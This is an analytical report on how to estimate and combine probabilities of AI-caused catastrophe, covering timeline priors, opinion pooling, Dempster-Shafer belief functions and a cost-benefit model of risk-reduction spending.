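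The Industrial Revolution is a common precedent for how much AI might change the economy. It transformed work and society without causing extinction, which suggests that enormous change needn't be fatal. But it is little help in judging whether people could control machines that make plans, because the machines of that period had no such ability.

Estimates of the risk from threatening inventions depend heavily on how one counts the inventions. None so far has caused human extinction. Under the prior Freitas-Groff uses, the chance that the next one will is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of past inventions. His lowest estimate, 0.61%, corresponds to 81 separate inventions, and his highest, 6.33%, to about seven broad categories. Grouping the same inventions into categories therefore raises the estimate about tenfold.

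Researchers also disagree about whether AI belongs in the same reference class as ordinary inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces firm speed limits. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both claims. The case for any reference class depends on who is right about these claims, so choosing one can't settle the dispute.

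People have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, but this record is poor evidence that the risk is low. Anyone alive to check would find the same record however high the risk had been, because nobody would be left if a prediction had come true. Rowe and Beard warn that this bias affects all estimates of extinction risk from historical data. Failed predictions of famines or wars are better evidence, since people survive those. They are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, though some warnings are better argued than others.

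Critics call this kind of exchange "reference-class tennis" because each side answers the other with its own favourite precedent. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a high or low estimate relies on. His own combinations put the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control between 5% and 60%. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between those two ranges.

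A range that wide is no help in choosing between estimates of 1% and 10%. It does put some burden of proof on people who are nearly certain of either doom or safety. They may have good reasons, but those reasons need to come from something specific to AI.

### Priors for a first occurrence

A prior for when AGI will arrive is easier to construct than one for whether it will be catastrophic. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI.

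The simplest approach is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, assume that every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which makes success in the first year 50% likely. After *n* failures, the chance for the next year falls to 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Davidson's version allows any first-year chance *f*:

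$$P(\text{success next year})=\frac{1}{1/f+n}$$

It is as if there had been 1/*f* imaginary years of research before the real ones, with a success in exactly one of them. A small *f* means many imaginary years, so the real failures make less difference. When the yearly chances of failure are multiplied together, most terms cancel, and the chance of success within the next *m* years is

$$P(\text{success within }m\text{ years})=\frac{m}{1/f+n+m-1}$$

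For AI in 2026, *n* is 70:

| First-year chance (*f*) | Chance next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Laplace's rule is a poor choice here because it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving by 1966. Treating each month as a trial would have raised that to 99%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly, and Davidson argues that a prior should reflect this.

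His preferred *f* is about 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years. He based it partly on eleven major scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years. He lowered the figure they suggested because he had picked successes. History contains perhaps two developments as transformative as AGI would be, which he calculates puts *f* below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in any year, but he considers them the least relevant comparison. He thinks all of these arguments are fairly weak, and favours a range for *f* from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

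Across that range, decades of failure are only weak evidence that AGI is far away. With *f* at 1/300, seventy years of failure reduce next year's chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. A much lower forecast has to come mainly from a belief that the problem was extremely hard to begin with.

Counting calendar years also treats 2026 as no more promising than 1960, although AI research now has far more people and computers. When Davidson counted growth in research effort instead, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. Counting growth in computing power gave 15%. His overall estimate in 2021 was 8%, and other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

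A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the framework, called the framework "useless" because AI research has no clear first trial. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection. He argues that the trials are only a convenient way to build a probability distribution over how much effort AGI needs, and that the distribution can be reasonable even if research doesn't consist of trials. That answers the objection about trials, but the value of *f* is still a judgment, and it affects the result more than anything else.

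These priors matter less once people can measure progress directly. Davidson notes that nobody needs one to predict when an iPhone will be released if Apple has announced the date, or to forecast a quantity that has been rising steadily towards a known target. The person in isolation hasn't heard that AI now does much of the coding at AI companies. To take two invented strengths of evidence, if she then saw evidence fifty times as likely if AGI is less than a decade away as if it isn't, a starting estimate of 12% would rise to 88%, and one of 2.6% would rise to 58%. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, they would rise to 99% and 96%. So forecasters of AGI now argue mostly about what the recent evidence means.

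Forecasters have no measurements of how close AI has come to disempowering humanity, so they can't extrapolate a trend, and their starting assumptions still matter.

### The case for stating a number

The classic defence of subjective probabilities concerns bets. Suppose someone sells a ticket for 30 cents that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by 2035, and another for 60 cents that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A customer who buys both pays 90 cents and collects a dollar whatever happens. The seller can avoid a certain loss only if her prices add up to at least a dollar. If she is equally willing to buy at those prices, they must add up to exactly a dollar. Similar arguments support the other rules of probability, and they apply to unique events as much as to dice.

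Coherence doesn't determine which betting prices a forecaster should choose. A 1% chance of AGI and a 99% chance of no AGI are as coherent as 90% and 10%. Nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on extinction, either. But she can still ask herself whether a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is more or less likely than drawing the one red ball from an urn of a hundred balls. If she can answer, she has a probability in mind, however rough.

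A more practical defence is that people have to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, but managers still had to choose whether to launch, and doing nothing about the warning was one of the choices.

A Metaculus employee similarly argued in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, and that calling a risk "negligible" is one of them. This is slightly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay only recommends policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. But they also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. They can't know that without estimating the risk with and without restrictions. A reader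 who commented on their essay also argued that forecasts too unreliable to justify restrictions are too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary.

People can describe a risk in the same words and still disagree widely about its probability. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10%, as Rowe and Beard note, so a 10% chance of human extinction would count as very unlikely. National security experts often prefer vague terms because they fear that precise ones would bias decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, point out that hardly anyone had properly tested whether that fear was justified. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, argues that subjective assessments in foreign policy can be useful, and that officials who avoid them make worse decisions.

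People also interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own limit at around 0.015%. They use the story to show that the numbers confuse people, but if Khan had called herself an optimist without giving a number, they might have assumed that she agreed with them.

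Stating probabilities as numbers can also expose mistakes in reasoning, as an example in the Metaculus reply happens to show. In it, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times her stated total. She has to change at least one of the three numbers, and she would not have discovered this if she had only called the risk remote.

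The last benefit is accountability. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before it happened. On 9 February, Al Jazeera had published "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The Metaculus employee chose this example knowing how it had turned out, and invasions have plenty of precedents. The example supports keeping a public record of forecasts on nearer events, but it doesn't show that the same forecasters can estimate the risk of extinction.

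How accurate a probability estimate must be depends on its purpose. An insurer needs an accurate one, while a government ranking several dangers may only need to know which are more likely. Rowe and Beard warn that estimates produced for one purpose are often used for another. In one case, a researcher deliberately understated the chance of nuclear war because he thought more people would take a lower figure seriously.

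### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every calculated risk depends on the calculation being sound. Ord and colleagues write the full probability of a catastrophe X as

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

where A means that the argument is sound. A safety report that puts the risk at one in a billion supplies only P(X | A). Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it does. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure.

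Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, an analysis estimated a chance of less than 2 in a billion per year that it would produce matter that could destroy the Earth. The argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but observers would find their own planet intact even in a universe where most were destroyed. Correcting the mistake lowered the estimated risk further. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that another physicist, discussing such dangers, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure that no human argument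 is reliable enough to support.

Ord and colleagues note that when an estimate is fairly high, a small chance of error hardly matters and might change 10% to 10.001%. But arguments about AI catastrophe are much less reliable than arguments in physics, so the correction can be large. Thorstad's estimate from Carlsmith's premises was about one in 4.5 million. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and would put the risk at 5% in that case, their overall estimate should be about 0.5%, over 20,000 times his figure. The correction also lowers very high estimates. If an argument gives a 95% chance of doom but has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5% if it were wrong, the overall risk is 68%.

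Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so anyone who makes this correction is guessing. Past errors provide some help in estimating P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and retractions catch only some of the serious flaws. They admit that the risk if the argument fails is much harder to estimate. That risk needn't be large. For example, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without any plausible mechanism, dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it.

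### Risk with and without a response

An estimate of extinction risk, even from asteroids, also includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. Scientists can estimate how often a giant asteroid would hit the Earth if nobody intervened, but, as titotal notes, there are no data on whether humanity would manage to deflect one.

In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are entirely useless. The reader pointed out that if asteroid deflection were certain to work, the overall chance of extinction from asteroids would be roughly zero, yet people would still need to prepare. For asteroids, one can instead ask what would happen without human action, and for climate change, one can at least imagine emissions continuing as though nobody cared about the climate. The reader saw no way to define a world without mitigation for AI, since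 there would be no AI without human action, and companies work on making AI controllable anyway because customers want products that do what they are told.

That goes too far, since decisions don't require such a baseline. A government considering a treaty needs to compare the risk with and without it. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 4% with the treaty and 20% without. One thinks the treaty has a 75% chance of being adopted, so her overall estimate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. The other is sure that it will fail, so his is 20%. Their overall estimates differ by 12 percentage points, even though they agree on how much the treaty would reduce the risk.

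The superforecasters' total for Carlsmith's premises was low largely because they expected people to stop dangerous AI in time. A government that relaxed its precautions because of that total would remove one of the reasons it was low. Rowe and Beard describe the same effect in reverse, where an overestimate prompts more prevention and so makes the catastrophe less likely. Unless a source states otherwise, Rowe and Beard assume that people will stay about as committed to prevention as they were when the estimate was made. Forecasters rarely state what they assume about prevention, and without that, readers can't tell whether a P(doom) fell because the problem looks easier or because people seem to be working harder on it.

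### Probability and confidence

Two people can give the same probability on very different grounds. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI lab, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear a risk high enough to ground an aircraft.

Using a moderate number to mean "I don't know" can lead to serious errors. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within fifty years, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. That looks modest in 2026, but the reason to accept it is the measured progress of AI,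 since ignorance alone would equally support a 1% chance of almost anything.

*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) recommends stating confidence separately from probability. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance because careful polling shows a tied race, or because she hasn't looked at the race. The paper breaks confidence down into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate could change with further information.

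In 2007, American intelligence officials were practically certain that a Syrian nuclear reactor belonged to a weapons programme. They couldn't find the rest of the programme, so they reported low confidence, and President Bush decided not to bomb the site. Four years later, President Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA team searching for him said 95%, while the agency's deputy director, who remembered its mistakes about Iraqi weapons, said 60%. After months of asking for better evidence, Obama ordered the raid when there was little more to learn and the people in the compound were increasingly likely to leave.

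Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether people can use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals imaginary decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, and varied the probability and each aspect of confidence separately. All three aspects affected how the professionals judged the decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the scheme to AI and find that forecasts of existential risk do badly on the reliability of the evidence and the range of opinion. They also argue that there is little evidence that could change anyone's estimate. The project that brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together supports this, since even one of the best tests they found would have left most of their disagreement in place. By contrast, forecasters moved their dates for AGI by years during 2026 as new measurements came in. Waiting a few months may therefore greatly improve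 an estimate of when AGI will arrive, but estimates of whether it will be catastrophic could remain almost as far apart until it arrives.

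## Combining estimates that disagree

Anyone who wants a single figure for AI risk has to combine estimates that disagree, and the method can matter more than the estimates. In the project that brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together, the median sceptic started at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. The ordinary average is about 12.6%, while the geometric mean of odds, another popular method, gives about 1.8%. The ordinary average would be that low only if the concerned median fell from 25% to 3.5%.

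### Averages and odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999 and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The geometric mean multiplies the two odds and takes the square root:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{999}\times\frac{1}{3}}\approx\frac{1}{54.7}$$

Odds of 1 to 54.7 are a probability of 1.8%.

The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simple defence of the ordinary average. Suppose one forecaster has taken all the evidence into account, the other adds nothing useful, and nobody can tell which is which. Each then has a 50% chance of being right, so the risk is 12.6%. If one of the two is right, an answer of 1.8% requires giving the concerned forecaster only a 7% chance of being the one.

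Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the case for the geometric mean is strongest when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently. The method's main attraction is that the result is the same whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The two forecasters move from 0.1% and 25% to 0.3% and 50%, and the geometric mean of their new odds is equivalent to a probability of 5.2%. Updating the old pooled figure of 1.8% also gives 5.2%. The ordinary average gives 25% if the forecasters update first and 30% if they pool first, so somebody could change the group's answer by choosing when to release the test result.

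This is a smaller problem for the ordinary average than it seems. If only one forecaster is right, the test result is also evidence about which one. The concerned forecaster thought that result more likely, so her weight should rise from 50% to 60%. The average is then 30% in either order.

The geometric mean has a problem too, because its result depends on how people divide up the outcomes. Suppose the sceptic's 0.1% consists of 0.09% for extinction and 0.01% for permanent disempowerment, while the concerned forecaster's 25% consists of 1% and 24%. Pooling extinction, disempowerment and survival separately, then rescaling the results to total 100%, gives a total risk of 0.9%. That is half the earlier figure, although neither forecaster has changed her total. The ordinary average is 12.6% whether or not the outcomes are split.

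The geometric mean is also more sensitive to very low estimates. If the sceptic had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall tenfold, to 0.18%, while the ordinary average would hardly move. Whether that is desirable depends on what the sceptic knows. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, one reader imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The ordinary average is about 1 in 100, which is far too high. Another reader replied with the example of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine people calculate that a random virus would almost never contain it, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The ten estimates are the same in both examples, so no formula that uses only the estimates can give a good answer in both.

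Track records somewhat favour the geometric mean. Readers in the same discussion reported that it and the median had consistently beaten the ordinary average on Metaculus questions. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* still recommends the geometric mean as the default, with exceptions. However, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that the ordinary average often beats more sophisticated methods, because those tend to fit past data too closely. Results on questions that resolve within a few years can't settle which method suits forecasts of extinction.

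The ordinary average seems the better starting point for combining the sceptics' estimate with the concerned group's. The two groups seem to differ mostly in worldview, and it is more natural to think that one worldview is roughly right than that the truth lies at the geometric mean of both. But weighting the groups equally is also an assumption, and a reader who gives the concerned group a 20% chance of being right would get a weighted average of about 5%.

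### When experts know different things, or the same things

Both averages always fall between the lowest and highest estimates. That is a mistake if the forecasters have separate evidence. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each start from a much lower probability and reach 90% using private information. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the panel's estimate should be above 90%.

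In such cases the right method is to multiply the odds and divide by the odds everyone started from:

$$o=\frac{o_1\times o_2}{o_0}$$

*o*₁ and *o*₂ are the two experts' odds, and *o*₀ is the shared starting point. With more experts, the formula divides by *o*₀ once for each expert after the first. Suppose two experts both say 25%. If they started from 50%, both found evidence against the event, and the combined estimate is 10%. If they started from 10%, both found evidence for it, and the combined estimate is 50%. For the 0.1% and 25% estimates of AI risk, a 50% starting point gives a combined estimate of 0.03%, and a 1% starting point gives 3.2%.

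AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and argue with the same people, so their evidence is far from independent, and treating it as independent can produce absurd results. If the same essay persuaded ten forecasters to move from 5% to 25%, their combined estimate should be 25%, but treating their evidence as independent would give odds of more than five million to one in favor of catastrophe.

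Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of sources with related errors is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where all *n* experts are equally accurate and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the equivalent number is

$$n^*=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If experts' errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, ten experts are as informative as 2.7 independent ones. This matches a rule of thumb in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, that ten similar experts may be as informative as two or three independent ones. Asking more people can never raise the number above 1/ρ, or 3.3. If the errors of the 241 language models that Julian Kauk questioned had a correlation of 0.5, the models would be as informative as two independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for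 those models or for human forecasters of AI catastrophe. Close agreement doesn't show that it is low, because people who share a mistake also agree.

The median avoids most of these calculations because it ignores how extreme the other estimates are, but it can be very unstable in a divided group. If all eleven sceptics in the project had said 0.1% and all eleven concerned participants 25%, one extra sceptic would have made the overall median 0.1%, and one extra concerned participant would have made it 25%. The ordinary average would have been 12% in the first case and 13% in the second.

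### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

None of these pooling methods accounts for how much evidence a forecaster thinks she has. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes taking this into account with an existing method called Dempster-Shafer theory.

Lohn starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one face is known to have a star. The theory calls this lower bound Belief. The chance could be as high as 4/6, because only two faces are known to be blank, and this upper bound is called Plausibility. If you assume that stars are as common on the hidden faces as on the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

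For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one, [C, N, I]. C is the certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is the certainty that there won't, and I is ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I, or everything except the evidence against it. He calculates the probability as

$$p=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which gives 1/3 as before.

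Very different views can produce the same probability. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%. An expert with the first triplet thinks she knows everything relevant, and her Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way, so her Belief is 0.001 and her Plausibility is 0.997.

Lohn applies this to the dispute between the sceptics, at 0.1%, and the concerned group, at 25%. The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. This is only a possibility, since nobody asked either group for these three numbers. Lohn acknowledges that the arguments they gave suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

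### Combining two experts

To show how the theory combines opinions, Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

Suppose the remaining 85% and 80% are all ignorance, so the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The calculation multiplies each part of one expert's view by each part of the other's. Multiplying the two experts' support for catastrophe gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. The first expert's support times the second's ignorance gives 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, and the first's ignorance times the second's support gives 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. These add up to a Belief of 0.32. The other 0.68 is ignorance, and the Plausibility of catastrophe is 1 because there is no evidence against it.

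If the remainder is instead evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying them assigns 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 to agreement on catastrophe, 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 to agreement on safety, and 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29 to contradiction. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.68) = 0.042. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

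Lohn also considers treating each expert as only 30% reliable, which turns 70% of each opinion into ignorance. If the experts have read the same articles, he recommends taking the geometric mean of each part of their triplets instead of using either rule. The last column of this table applies his probability formula to all the results:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C+N) |
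|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 | 4.2% |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 | 16% |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 | 16% |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Geometric mean | 0.052 | 0.75 | 17% |

### Problems with the proposal

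The 100% in the table comes from a defect in the probability formula. The formula gives an expert with weak evidence for catastrophe and none against it a probability of 100%, however ignorant she is. It divides ignorance in the same proportions as the known evidence, which is reasonable for a die but hard to justify for AI. Splitting the ignorance evenly would be about as defensible, and would change the die's probability of a star to 5/12 and the nearly ignorant expert's probability from 25% to almost 50%.

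The 4.2% is also odd because both experts gave much higher figures. When experts express no ignorance, Dempster's rule is the same as multiplying their odds from a starting point of 50%, which few people would choose for an unprecedented catastrophe. An estimate of 15% therefore counts as strong evidence of safety. If the two experts had started from 5%, their estimates of 15% and 20% would be evidence of danger, and the combined estimate would be 46%.

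Dempster's rule gives even stranger results when experts strongly disagree. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, recount an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure it is concussion. Each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has ruled out, so Dempster's rule treats it as certain. Similarly, if one forecaster were 99% sure of extinction and another 99% sure that all would go well, and each gave 1% to permanent disempowerment, the rule would treat disempowerment as certain.

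Dempster's rule still has defenders. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, calls it the most controversial part of the theory but argues that Zadeh's objection doesn't apply under a different interpretation of the weights. The absurd result came from treating both doctors as infallible, so a simpler response is to allow for mistakes. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable and assigns the other 10% to ignorance, the rule gives the tumour 1% and the other two diagnoses 47% each, which is sensible. But this requires a reliability score for every expert, and nobody has a good way to produce one for forecasters of AI catastrophe.

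Yager's rule avoids the false certainty, but with more than two experts the result can depend on the order in which they are combined. If a third expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] joins Lohn's pair, combining the first two and then adding her gives a Belief of 0.08. Starting with her and the 20% expert, and adding the 15% expert last, gives 0.06. Sentz and Ferson explain that an analyst can avoid this dependence on order by keeping the contradictions separate until the end, which gives 0.0075. But if ten experts all hold [0.25, 0.75, 0], that version gives a combined ignorance of 94%, even though they agree completely and claim to know everything relevant.

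Lohn acknowledges much of this. He says that different rules can give strange and varied results, which he calls an important shortcoming, and that no technique is always best. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit as probability, because experts are still putting numbers on something unknowable. These numbers may even be less accurate, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Among other questions, he suggests asking experts what fraction of the information needed for the assessment they have, which they could answer only if they knew how much they were missing.

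High Plausibility is also easy to misread as high risk. With no evidence, the triplet is [0, 0, 1], so catastrophe and safety both have a Plausibility of 1. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" could motivate stronger policies. But a policymaker who sees only the number for catastrophe could be alarmed by almost any subject that nobody has studied.

In the best part of the brief, Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for the risk and how strong it is against it. The answers would help explain why two forecasters disagree, even if nobody turned them into numbers or applied any of the combination rules.

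### Ranges of probabilities

A simpler way to express ignorance is to give a range. Sentz and Ferson describe a machine failure that one of three components must have caused. An engineer who knows about only the first component gives it a 30% chance of having caused the failure. If she has to use single probabilities, she might assign 35% to each of the others, which looks precise even though she knows nothing about either. With ranges, she can give each of them a chance of 0 to 70%.

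For a single expert, a range can convey nearly everything in Lohn's triplet. The chance of a star on his die is between 1/6 and 4/6, which are its Belief and Plausibility. The expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] could say "somewhere between 0.1% and 99.7%", which would make clear how little she was claiming. Combined results are harder to interpret as ranges. Lohn warns that after experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility may no longer be limits on a probability. For example, Yager's rule combined estimates of 15% and 20% into a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32, both outside the range of the original estimates.

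Reporting a range shows the disagreement without requiring a choice of pooling rule. The Cambridge book *Opinion Pooling* includes this approach alongside the averages. For the sceptics and the concerned group, the range is 0.1% to 25%. If both accept that a new test result is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the range becomes 0.3% to 50%. The result is the same whether they update before or after combining their views.

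The main drawback of reporting the full range of estimates is that it can never narrow as more people are included. Estimates from the reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and adding a hundred moderate reviewers would not have narrowed that range. Reporting only the middle half of the estimates solves this problem but leaves out the most extreme ones, even if one of them is right. A range also doesn't show whether most estimates are near the top or the bottom, so it is more useful with the individual estimates listed beside it.

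## Deciding under uncertain risk estimates

A government that hears estimates from 0.1% to 25% still has to decide what to do about AI, and it can sometimes choose well without settling on a number. The usual starting point is expected value. A precaution is worth its cost if

$$(P_0-P_1)\times L>C$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities of catastrophe without and with the precaution, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *C* is the cost of the precaution.

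The value of a precaution depends on how much it lowers the risk, so a high P(doom) doesn't by itself justify any particular policy. One official might put P(doom) at 30% and think a licensing law would lower it to 29.9%, while another puts it at 2% and thinks the same law would halve it. The second official has ten times as much reason to support the law, because they expect it to lower the risk by 1 percentage point rather than 0.1. Someone who thinks catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does has no reason to take precautions against it.

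### Jones's calculation

The economist Charles Jones applies this kind of reasoning to extinction from AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a life when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. He also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Limiting its spread cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP.

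His model has these main inputs:

| Input | Central value | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

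Spending has diminishing returns, so if one year's GDP halves the removable risk, another year's GDP halves what is left. In the central version, which gives no weight to future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports for Stanford's business school that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

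The 15.8% figure can't be right, even on Jones's own inputs. Once he allows for discounting and for people being ten years older when the danger arrives, removing the whole 1% risk is worth about 1.2 years' GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and removes only a third of the risk, which is worth about 0.4 years' GDP. The figure appears to be too high because the model's equation measures spending in ten-year blocks of GDP but the value of life in single years of consumption, which overvalues lives tenfold.

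The following correction is this report's own. When the units match, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero, and most of the random simulations would also give zero. Each of Jones's results for a ten-year period applies to a risk ten times higher than he states. For example, he recommends spending 8.3% of GDP a year for a risk of 0.5%, but the corrected model gives that amount for a risk of 5%.

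Jones's case for heavy spending therefore holds if the risk is 5%, the median in AI Impacts' surveys. If the risk is 1%, the case depends on the model's other inputs. Giving weight to one future generation as large as today's population, as Jones does in a variant, raises the corrected figure from zero to about 5% of GDP. The model may also underestimate how much the first dollars spent would reduce the risk. It implies that spending 1% of GDP for ten years would remove only 7% of the removable risk. If the first dollars were about two and a half times as effective as that, some spending would be worthwhile even at a 1% risk.

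### Pascal's wager and false precision

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning among people who treat extinction as unfathomably bad because it would prevent all future lives. By this reasoning, if the loss is large enough, any probability of extinction outweighs every other concern.

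This objection doesn't apply to calculations like Jones's, where the loss is finite. At $10 million a life, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth $10 per American, or about $3.4 billion for the whole country. That would justify a research programme but not reorganising the economy. Shulman and Thornley defend this ordinary cost-benefit analysis in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*. They argue that it already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, and that democratic governments can't use the argument from future generations because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

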